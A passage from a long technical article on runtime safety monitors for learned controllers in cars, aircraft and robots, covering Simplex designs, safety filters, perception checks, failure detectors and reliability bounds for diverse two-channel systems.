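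Predicting further ahead improved the monitor's results up to a point. When it predicted one step ahead, it activated its fallback about 17 times per run, and the car completed 52% of its trips. With four steps, it activated the fallback about five times per run, and the car completed 72%. On trips without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

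The fallback had been active in all 30 trips that still failed. It slows the car in its lane, which cannot get the car back to a checkpoint it has missed. This monitor rejects commands outright, and one that could propose a different route might save more trips.

The monitor also checked for exactly the kinds of faults the researchers had inserted, which involved checkpoints, restricted zones and the remaining budget. It would treat a road that had closed that morning as a restricted zone only if somebody had updated the map.

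### When the limits conflict

When a filter enforces several limits, there may be no command that satisfies all of them. For example, a car may need to brake at 2 metres per second squared or more to avoid an obstacle ahead, but at no more than 1 to avoid being hit by a lorry close behind.

RSS avoids this conflict by making the car behind responsible for the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if the car in front also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, the rules could require it to accelerate and brake at the same time. With their definitions, the limits from different cars can always be combined. The drawback is that the car may brake in front of a lorry that cannot stop, because the lorry driver would be at fault.

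Other designs rank the limits, as *SOTER on ROS* does. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of the area where it may fly. One approach gives each danger its own monitor and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft avoids the ground but may cross the geofence. A combined monitor could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take much more time and money to develop. With separate monitors, engineers also have to verify the part that chooses between them.

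Sometimes even a single limit is impossible to meet. If a car pulls out and stops 30 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second, the margin is already negative. The filter in the braking example would require about 6.5 metres per second squared of braking, but the vehicle can brake at only 6. No safe command exists, so the software needs a default. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases. Here it would brake as hard as possible, and the vehicle would hit the stopped car at about 6 metres per second instead of 20.

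A filter can also run out of safe commands because its model is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, but the filter's model uses 6. The filter starts to act at a gap of 60 metres, and after about 0.8 seconds it requires more braking than the car can produce. The car then hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Under the same conditions, a car with a switching monitor that let it hold its speed and braked fully at 33 metres would hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. Gentle early braking therefore gives some protection against overestimating how hard the car can brake, although neither monitor's safety guarantee holds.

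### Controllers that lean on the filter

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process in which software earns a score for good results. A filter can prevent accidents during this training. But if it corrects every dangerous command without any signal to the controller, the controller may never learn which commands are dangerous. This happened when Phan and colleagues trained networks on a backup's replacement commands.

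*CBF-RL* (2025) compares several ways of using a control barrier function to train a simulated robot. A controller trained only with the function filtering its commands performed well while the filter was on, but much worse when the researchers switched it off. Another controller trained with the same filter but also lost points for proposing unsafe commands. In the paper's example, only this controller reached its goal with the filter off.

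Leaving the filter out of training causes a different problem. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a controller that doesn't account for its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. In *FAITH* (2026), a controller that was not trained through the filter scored lower because it had not adapted to the corrections, and it tended to propose more unsafe commands. *FAITH* also trains the filter itself, because an exact one is hard to derive for complex robots. This makes filters available for more machines, but engineers lose the advantage of a monitor simple enough to verify.

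*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* also proves that training behind a filter need not reduce a controller's eventual performance, as long as the filter stays on in service. But if the filter fails, or its model of the road is wrong, a controller that has learned to rely on it may do worse than one that never had a filter. Engineers can check for this dependence by simulating the controller with the filter off. Driving records made with the filter on could hide it unless they include every command the filter changed and by how much.

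## Can a monitor tell when the learned system misperceives the world?

The braking formulas in a Simplex monitor or a safety filter use the distance to the obstacle ahead. If the perception network fails to detect a stopped car, the monitor has no distance to check and approves a command to accelerate. Ferreira and colleagues point out that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception without checking it.

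An error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position can do as much harm. Suppose a car has 0.85 metres of space on each side in its lane, and its software places it a metre too far to the left. The controller steers a metre to the right to get back to the centre, and the car ends up 15 centimetres over the line. A monitor that uses the same position estimate would not detect the error.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in its path. In the fourth, the Tempe crash, the software kept changing the pedestrian's classification.

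A monitor can check the perception network's output against a simpler detector that uses another sensor, or look for contradictions over time and between sensors. It can also test whether an image resembles the training data, or use a second network trained to predict when the first is likely to fail. The perception network's own confidence score is easier to use than any of these, but it is a poor guide to whether the network is right.

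### Why a confidence score is not a probability

A classification network gives each type of object a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100, usually with the same exponential formula that attention uses. If a network gives an object 6 for "van", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bicycle", "van" gets about 98%. This percentage measures how far "van" is ahead of the others. Halving all three scores would keep their order but reduce the percentage to 82%.

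The network gives each category a percentage score, and training adjusts these scores to fit the training images. But a large network can fit those images almost perfectly and then give equally high scores to wrong answers on new images. The scores also have to add up to 100 even when none of the categories is right. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs. Any answer the network gives will be wrong, and its score may still be high.

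Engineers can measure how much a network's confidence differs from its accuracy. If only 700 of 1,000 detections with about 90% confidence are right, they can rescale the scores so that 90% becomes 70%. The correction holds only for images similar to those used to measure it. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, warn that a network can become less accurate in changed conditions without becoming less confident. And if a network misses an object entirely, a monitor has no confidence score to check for that object.

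Training several networks separately and comparing their answers gives a better estimate of uncertainty. If five networks give a shape in the road a 90%, 85%, 60%, 20% and 10% chance of being a pedestrian, their disagreement is a warning. Running one network several times with random parts of it switched off takes less computation. But networks that learned from the same images may all give the same wrong answer. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues note in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that such estimates can flag unreliable outputs but cannot give a firm guarantee.

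### A simpler detector on another sensor

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to perception by adding a second obstacle detector, simple enough for engineers to work out exactly what it can detect. This detector, a geometric program called Depth Clustering, uses a laser scanner's measurements of the distance to many points around the car. It separates ground points from obstacle points and groups neighbouring obstacle points together. It can process a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on a single core of a small onboard processor.

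The monitor doesn't need to recognise the obstacles it detects. Bansal and colleagues show that a car can avoid collisions if it knows the whole area that obstacles occupy, even if it can't tell one obstacle from another. Knowing an obstacle's type helps the car predict its movement and drive better, but the learned system can handle that. The monitor needs an obstacle's height only to tell whether the car can pass underneath, as with an overhead road sign.

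The program is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the program's settings. An obstacle has to be taller to qualify at a greater distance. For illustration, let k be 0.01 and b be 0.1 metres. The program will then always detect an obstacle half a metre tall within 40 metres. If the car needs half a second before it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop within that distance from about 19 metres per second, which becomes its speed limit. If the monitor also has to protect against obstacles 30 centimetres tall, the range falls to 20 metres and the speed limit to about 13 metres per second. The guarantee never covers anything lower than 10 centimetres.

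When the program finds an obstacle in the car's way that the network has missed, the monitor brings the car to a complete stop.

This is a much stronger guarantee than any confidence score can give, but it covers only the existence of obstacles. It doesn't cover potholes, which have no height above the road, or red traffic lights, which are not in the car's way. The proof also assumes that the scanner is working properly and that obstacles are stationary. It still holds for a car moving away, because that leaves more room to stop, but not for a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car pulling out of a side street.

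### Letting the network help the monitor

Perception Simplex can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it sometimes stops for a parked car that the vehicle would have passed safely. Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by letting the monitor use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The vehicle still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores obstacles further to the side.

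Safety standards normally prohibit a verified monitor from relying on an unverified network. Bansal and colleagues argue that the monitor may use one of the network's outputs if that output and the network's obstacle detection don't depend on each other. The monitor can't use an output that feeds into obstacle detection, because a single fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. They also exclude outputs calculated from the detected obstacles, because using them would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

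They tested the design in a driving simulator, running each system 10 times in each scenario. To imitate the network missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Trips completed, obstacle in own lane | Collisions, obstacle in next lane | Trips completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
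| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information raised the completion rate from 10% to 70% without causing a collision. Completed trips took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone. All runs took place in clear daylight without other traffic, so the results are evidence that the mechanism works but can't be used to estimate how much it would help on real roads.

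With either monitor, the car never completed a trip when an obstacle was in its own lane, because the researchers ended each run after an emergency stop. To avoid such stops, the monitor in Synergistic Simplex can also send the obstacle's location to the planning software, which then has a chance to steer around it. The driving network in the first simulator could not accept this information, so the researchers tested this feature in another simulator with different planning software. The car completed 29 of 39 runs there.

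Cooperation has a price when the network makes two mistakes at once. Suppose it misses a stopped car and also misplaces the lane boundary, so that the stopped car appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex would only release the accelerator. To compare the designs in such cases, let f₁ be the chance that a lane error leads to a failure by itself, f₂ the chance that an unmonitored obstacle error does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. When both errors are present, the chance of failure is:

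- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor

If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.4, these come to 20%, 36% and 60%. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk because neither design's guarantee covers lane errors. But the lane boundaries and the obstacle list came from the same driving network and sensors, so glare might well cause errors in both. The paper treats the two outputs as independent because neither is an input to the other, but that does not make simultaneous errors unlikely.

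### Contradictions over time and between sensors

A consistency check compares the network's outputs over the last few images, so it doesn't need a second detector. If a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second and the network places the obstacle 40 metres ahead, it should place it 38 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. A monitor can raise an alarm if the obstacle instead vanishes from the network's output, jumps sideways or changes from a vehicle to a bicycle, as it could have done in Tempe.

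A monitor that checks whether the network's list of detected objects is consistent from one image to the next cannot detect an obstacle that the network misses in every image, because a list that never includes the obstacle is consistent. Sudden appearances are also ambiguous. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) tested a monitor that treated an object suddenly appearing in front of the car as a possible false detection. A real pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars looks much the same. That monitor stopped the car in either case, but one that deleted such objects from the list would sometimes delete a pedestrian.

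A monitor can also compare the network's answer with one from different sensors. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, did this for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Three monitors estimate the same distance in other ways:

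- The GPS monitor adds up measurements of the aircraft's velocity.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up measurements of the aircraft's acceleration.

The system normally relies on GPS. It switches to the vision monitor if GPS is unavailable or has the larger estimated error, and to the inertial monitor if both are unavailable. Inertial estimates are the last resort because their errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position estimate off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute.

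The monitors can let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty. This avoids some unnecessary stops on a runway, where a stationary aircraft is itself a hazard.

The engineers used badly trained networks to provoke failures. One network was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon, while another was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. According to Cofer, the monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe.

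Cofer shows individual runs without giving a success rate, so the monitors can catch a network that is plainly unsuited to the lighting, but we don't know how often they would miss a smaller error. An error in one monitor could also affect the others, because the vision monitor corrects the GPS monitor's position and the inertial monitor starts from the best of their estimates. If the vision monitor mistook another painted line for the centreline, the error could spread to the other two.

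Taxiing suits this kind of check because the centreline's location is known in advance, so an accurate aircraft position is enough to test the network's output. The same check would not work for pedestrians, because no database contains their locations.

### Images unlike the training data

Another monitor in the Collins system checked whether the camera image was representative of the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple version of this idea on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (how varied the image is). For each property, the researchers recorded the range of values in the training images, excluding extremes such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects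 any new image with a value outside one of these ranges.

The researchers then damaged 2,212 test images in various ways. At the highest level of added brightness, the network was wrong on about 60% of images. The monitor rejected every image, so it caught all the errors but also rejected the 40% or so that the network got right. With slight random noise, it rejected nearly every image, although the network was still right on 68% of them.

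By contrast, under a moderate blur, like looking through frosted glass, the network was more likely to be right about the images the monitor rejected than about those it accepted. The network was wrong on 39% of the blurred images. The monitor rejected 16% of the images the network got wrong and 22% of those it got right.

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily difficult for a network, and networks also fail on familiar images. Four overall properties are also a poor guide to what an image contains. For example, a photograph of an overturned truck on a sunny day could have ordinary values for all four.

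Another check uses values from inside the network. Dario and colleagues recorded values from the network's last layer whenever it correctly located the runway in a training image, then drew boxes around groups of similar values. If a new detection produces values outside every box, the monitor rejects it. On undamaged images, this check caught almost as many errors as the four-property test, with fewer than half as many false alarms. But with heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the check caught only about one in 17 of those errors. The check depends on the network's own calculations, so anything that disrupts them can also disrupt the check.

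### A second network that predicts errors

Vardal and colleagues train a monitor to predict when a road-sign classifier will do badly. They start with clear photographs of signs and degrade them in controlled ways. To add haze, for example, they replace each pixel x with

(1 − ε)x + εC

where C is the colour of the haze and ε its strength, from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing but haze). They also add blur, and combine the two at different strengths. Five strengths of each would give 25 sets of images.

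They then run the classifier on each set and record its accuracy. If it is right more than 70% of the time, they label every image in the set "normal". If it is right between 40% and 70% of the time, the label means the car should limit its speed. Below 40%, it means the car should stop or hand over to a person. They train a second network to predict the label from the image alone, so that on the road the monitor can estimate how reliable the classifier is without knowing the correct answer.

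This method targets errors directly, so it can accept unfamiliar images that the classifier handles well. But each label describes a whole set of images. If the classifier is 75% accurate in light haze, the monitor learns to treat all lightly hazy images as normal, including the quarter that the classifier misreads. The monitor also learns about only the kinds of damage that the engineers simulated. A sticker that makes the classifier mistake one sign for another leaves the photograph sharp and clear, so the image contains nothing the monitor was trained to flag. The monitor is also a neural network, and nobody can fully verify it either.

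### Measuring the benefit and the cost

Guerin and colleagues compare perception monitors with three measures. *Safety gain* is the amount of danger a monitor removes, *residual hazard* is the danger that remains, and *availability cost* is the useful operation lost because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the danger without the monitor.

In the simplest version, an engineer counts images. Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 out of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 70 of those, along with 90 of the 900 that the detector got right. As shares of all 1,000 images, the safety gain is 7% (errors rejected), the residual hazard is 3% (errors missed) and the availability cost is 9% (correct results rejected). If the engineer counted accidents instead of images, the coverage would be the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard.

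Dario and colleagues report these measures for their runway monitors on undamaged images. They combined the four-property test and the box check with a third monitor, which uses the aircraft's position and angle to check whether it is on a normal landing approach.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Landing approach | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
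| Four image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Box check inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it, and rejecting that many at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%. The four-property test alone did hardly better than chance, while the box check was about twice as good as chance. The researchers conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, though they chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach and better ones may exist.

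Scoring a monitor image by image can also make it look much better than it is. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with emergency braking and a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke or sun flare. The monitor checked image contrast and the consistency of the detected objects. It had a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6% and an availability cost of only 6.5% when scored by image.

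Without the monitor, 15% of the simulations ended in an accident. The monitor prevented 50% of these accidents (its coverage) but reduced availability by 80%. Availability fell this much because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. If a monitor had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each image, a car would have an 11% chance of getting through the simulation's 220 images without stopping. A system that let the car resume after a false alarm would lose less time.

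Safety gain can even be negative. Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone that has to choose an emergency landing site, with a monitor that rejects dangerous ones. If the monitor rejects a safe site and there is no other, the drone opens a parachute and comes down wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the danger when judged by the sites it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would actually land.

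### Robots that follow written instructions

Some newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the drawer", into movements. A distance rule can keep such a robot from hitting people, but it can't detect whether the robot has picked up the wrong cup. Researchers therefore train separate detectors to recognise when a task is going wrong.

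*FailureSpot* (2026) describes a detector that calculates a failure score at each moment. It sets the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method borrowed from an earlier detector, *SAFE* (2025). The researchers record scores during successful runs and choose a threshold that, for example, 95% of those runs stay below from start to finish. The threshold can vary during the task because some stages normally produce higher scores than others.

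Setting the limit from successful runs controls false alarms only on similar runs. It doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A new task may also produce different scores even when nothing is wrong, so *FailureSpot* trains its detector on three tasks and tests it on seven others.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does. On six real-world tasks, including stacking objects and working in a kitchen, each detector did well on some tasks, but only the combination did well on nearly all. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If each detector wrongly interrupts 5% of successful runs, the pair may interrupt up to 10%.

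Recognising the type of failure is harder, at least on unfamiliar tasks. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether a detector can identify the type of failure after its first alarm. On a real robot, one version was right 54% of the time on tasks from its training but only 22% of the time on new ones, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Two other versions did slightly better or about the same on familiar tasks, but worse than guessing on new ones. In simulation, which had more failure types to choose from, accuracy fell from 34% on familiar tasks to about 26% on new ones, still above the 14% expected from guessing.

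These figures measure how well the detector identifies the type of failure, not how often it detects one. The type may not matter for a robot arm that can safely freeze after any alarm. But a robot carrying a hot pan needs to respond differently to losing its grip than to having picked up the wrong pan, and on an unfamiliar task the detector would give it little help in choosing a response.

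## How far does a second check reduce the accident rate?

Suppose a learned controller fails to respond to one stopped car in every 1,000, and a separate monitor also misses one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure by the controller makes a failure by the monitor no more likely, both will miss the same car only once in a million. But if the controller misses a car in fog, the monitor may well miss it too. If the monitor misses one in ten of the cars that the controller misses, both fail once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

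Reliability engineers use "demand" for an occasion when a safety system has to act, and "channel" for a system that can respond to it. They have argued since the 1980s about how much a second channel reduces the chance of failure.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Much of that argument concerned N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer follows the majority of their outputs. Its supporters assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the task with each other, and each program had to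 pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

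Some pairs of programs had extreme overlap in their failures. For example, one California program failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia program failed on. The California program failed on only 936 inputs in total, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

The shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

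Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one small problem and that their result didn't show N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of their 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake, and changing the language or the agent did not remove it. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs written in different languages failed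 on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that followed the majority failed 131 times. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would be about 173. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contained at least two programs that had never failed on their own, so the majority was certain to be right. A second channel with no faults helped much more than one that was only expected to have different faults.

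### Situations that are hard for both

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, analysed why separately developed programs fail together. Some situations are harder than others, and a situation that defeats one channel is probably one of the hard ones. In their model, the probability that both channels fail is

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

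where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. The terms θ₁ and θ₂ measure difficulty. For each situation, they give the chance that a channel developed in a certain way would fail in it. Their covariance is the average of θ₁ × θ₂ over all situations, minus p₁p₂. It is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both channels.

Suppose 1% of a car's approaches to stopped vehicles happen in low sun. The controller and the monitor each miss 10% of the vehicles in low sun and none at other times, so each misses one in 1,000 overall. If their misses in low sun are independent, the chance that both miss the same vehicle is 1% × 10% × 10%, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall miss rates gives only one in a million. The difference is the covariance between their misses.

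*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that the more the difficulty varies between situations, the larger the error from multiplying the two channels' miss rates to estimate how often both miss. If both channels in the example missed one vehicle in 1,000 in every kind of light, the covariance would be zero and multiplying the rates would give the correct answer.

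The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the controller's camera fails only in low sun, the monitor's laser scanner fails only in heavy rain, and low sun and heavy rain never occur together. Each channel still misses one vehicle in 1,000, but they never miss the same one. Littlewood and Miller showed that two channels can, in theory, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, and that developing the channels by different methods makes joint failures less likely. This is a good reason to give the monitor a different kind of sensor from the controller's.

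Even a small change of input is sometimes enough to prevent a repeated failure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a study in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had made Knight and Leveson's programs fail, then ran the programs again. Depending on the fault, the chance of another failure ranged from zero to 99%. A monitor that uses the next camera image might therefore catch some mistakes and repeat almost all of the others.

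The formula is much less helpful for predicting how safe a particular car will be, because nobody knows the covariance. Engineers could estimate it by counting joint failures, but they would have to wait for enough to occur, just as they would if they counted crashes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Littlewood and colleagues found no reports of catastrophic software design failures in service among the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs, but too little data had been published to show how much the diversity had contributed.

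### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply two small probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. The idea grew out of Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor with two systems that can each shut it down on their own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too much for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and doesn't depend on software.

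Because the secondary system is so simple, its designers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "perfect", meaning that it will never fail to act when it should, however long it operates. They leave out hardware failures, which engineers can model separately. A regulator may not be certain that the system is perfect but can give a probability that it isn't.

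Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

The proof has four steps:

1. An accident requires both channels to fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so an accident requires the complex channel to fail and the simple one to be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The chance of an accident is then the chance that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
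4. The simple channel either has a fault or it doesn't, and this is equally true on every demand. Knowing which is the case says nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on the next demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The last step does not work for two ordinary channels, because if one fails, the demand was probably hard, and the other is more likely to fail too. An imperfection, by contrast, is a lasting property of the channel, so it does not indicate how hard a particular demand is.

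Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with two urns in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017). One urn holds a ball for every possible demand, with black balls for the demands that the complex channel can't handle. The other holds a ball for every program that the simple channel's developers might have written, with black balls for the faulty programs. The colour of the ball drawn from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

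Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻³ for p and 10⁻² for q as plausible values for a well-designed system. The bound is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 100,000 demands. This would be a large saving in testing. According to Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. Showing one in 100,000 the same way would take about 460,000.

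### Where the two numbers come from

Engineers can measure p, at least down to about one in 10,000, by testing the complex channel on randomly chosen demands. The tests have to resemble real operation, and the testers have to be able to tell a right response from a wrong one. Both conditions are easier to meet for a reactor's temperatures and pressures than for a crowded street.

Nobody can measure q in this way, because there is only one simple channel and it either has a fault or doesn't. The number expresses an expert's degree of belief, based on how simple the design is, how thoroughly engineers have analysed it and whether it has passed every test, since a single failure would prove it imperfect. A mathematical proof that the program meets its specification is strong evidence, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby think values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible,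 but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such a number.

Doubts about p and q can also be correlated. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the designers misunderstood what the system has to do. If they did, the complex channel fails once in 100 demands, and the simple one has a 10% chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, neither channel has any faults. On average, p is 10⁻³ and q is 10⁻², which multiply to 10⁻⁵. But the actual risk is 10% × 1% × 10%, or 10⁻⁴, which is ten times higher because the same misunderstanding would affect both channels.

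Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that something defeats both channels together:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p × q

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for claims about common-cause failure. The total becomes 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Improving the channels further would achieve little. If p and q were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of C.

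An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a common-cause failure of this kind. Two of its engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one its health check rated higher. That computer produced correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. Another computer monitored the fuel levels separately and produced a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning system was designed to suppress it unless both fuel computers had failed. The flawed health check had therefore disabled both the pumps and the alarm. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

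Littlewood and Rushby think a better monitor would have checked whether the fuel was properly distributed between the tanks. It could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight and would have been unlikely to raise a false one.

### Counting unnecessary interventions

The bound so far covers only accidents that the monitor should have prevented. A second channel that can stop the machine by itself can also stop it unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby call a missed intervention a Type 1 failure and an unnecessary one a Type 2 failure.

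A monitor may be perfect in one respect and not in the other. The calculation therefore needs two probabilities of imperfection, q₁ for missed interventions and q₂ for unnecessary ones. Let F be how often the controller causes a dangerous situation and f how often an imperfect monitor would intervene unnecessarily. If a missed intervention costs c₁ and an unnecessary one costs c₂, the risk per hour is at most

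c₁(M₁ + F × q₁) + c₂(M₂ + f × q₂)

where M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed and unnecessary interventions caused by parts that the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

Suppose a controller causes one dangerous situation every 10,000 hours, and q₁ and q₂ are both 1%. Suppose also that the monitor stops the car unnecessarily once every 10 hours, and that the two systems share no parts. If an unnecessary stop does a thousandth as much harm as an accident, missed interventions and unnecessary stops contribute equally to the risk, and together they come to 2% of the risk without a monitor. If an unnecessary stop does a tenth as much harm, they come to 101%, and the car would be slightly safer without the monitor.

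Unnecessary interventions matter so much because dangerous situations are rare, while a monitor has many chances a second to raise a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that q₂ must be extremely small, perhaps one in a million, unless a false alarm does little harm or tests show that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise one. For the A340, an unnecessary warning would only have made the pilots check the fuel, but an automatic intervention on a road or in the air can itself cause an accident.

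### Can a learned monitor claim the bound?

A neural network that checks another neural network is almost certainly imperfect, because its developers expect it to misjudge some images and tests usually show that it does. So q is effectively 1, and the bound is just p, the controller's failure rate without a monitor. The learned monitor may still prevent many accidents, but engineers would have to test the two networks together to find out how many.

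Zhao and colleagues offer a weaker standard that might seem more promising. They call a channel "quasi-perfect" if its probability of failure is below some tiny number ε, so that it will probably never fail during its working life. If q is now the probability that the monitor falls short of this standard, then

P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − q) + p × q

A reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year has a 99% chance of getting through 50 years without a failure of that system if ε is about 10⁻⁴. A fleet of cars that met a million dangerous situations a year would need an ε of around 10⁻⁸ to have the same chance of getting through even one year. Testing alone could show that a network is that reliable only if the network handled hundreds of millions of realistic dangerous situations without a mistake.

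Monitors that aren't learned do better, but not as well as their simplicity suggests. A braking rule's arithmetic may well be free of faults, but the rule acts on a measured distance, which is a proxy for the danger the designers care about. Littlewood and Rushby point out that such a measurement matches reality better in some situations than in others. Its reliability therefore varies from one demand to the next, whereas the proof requires a property that stays constant. In 1997 a monitor on an American Airlines flight worked exactly as designed and blanked the pilots' instruments during a stall, because its designers had assumed that an aircraft could not roll as fast as this one did.

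The geometric detector in Perception Simplex, with its proven ability to detect stationary obstacles above a certain height, shows how much of the bound might survive. Suppose obstacles of this kind account for 90% of the controller's failures, and the monitor can do nothing about the rest. With a q of 1%, the chance of an accident is at most

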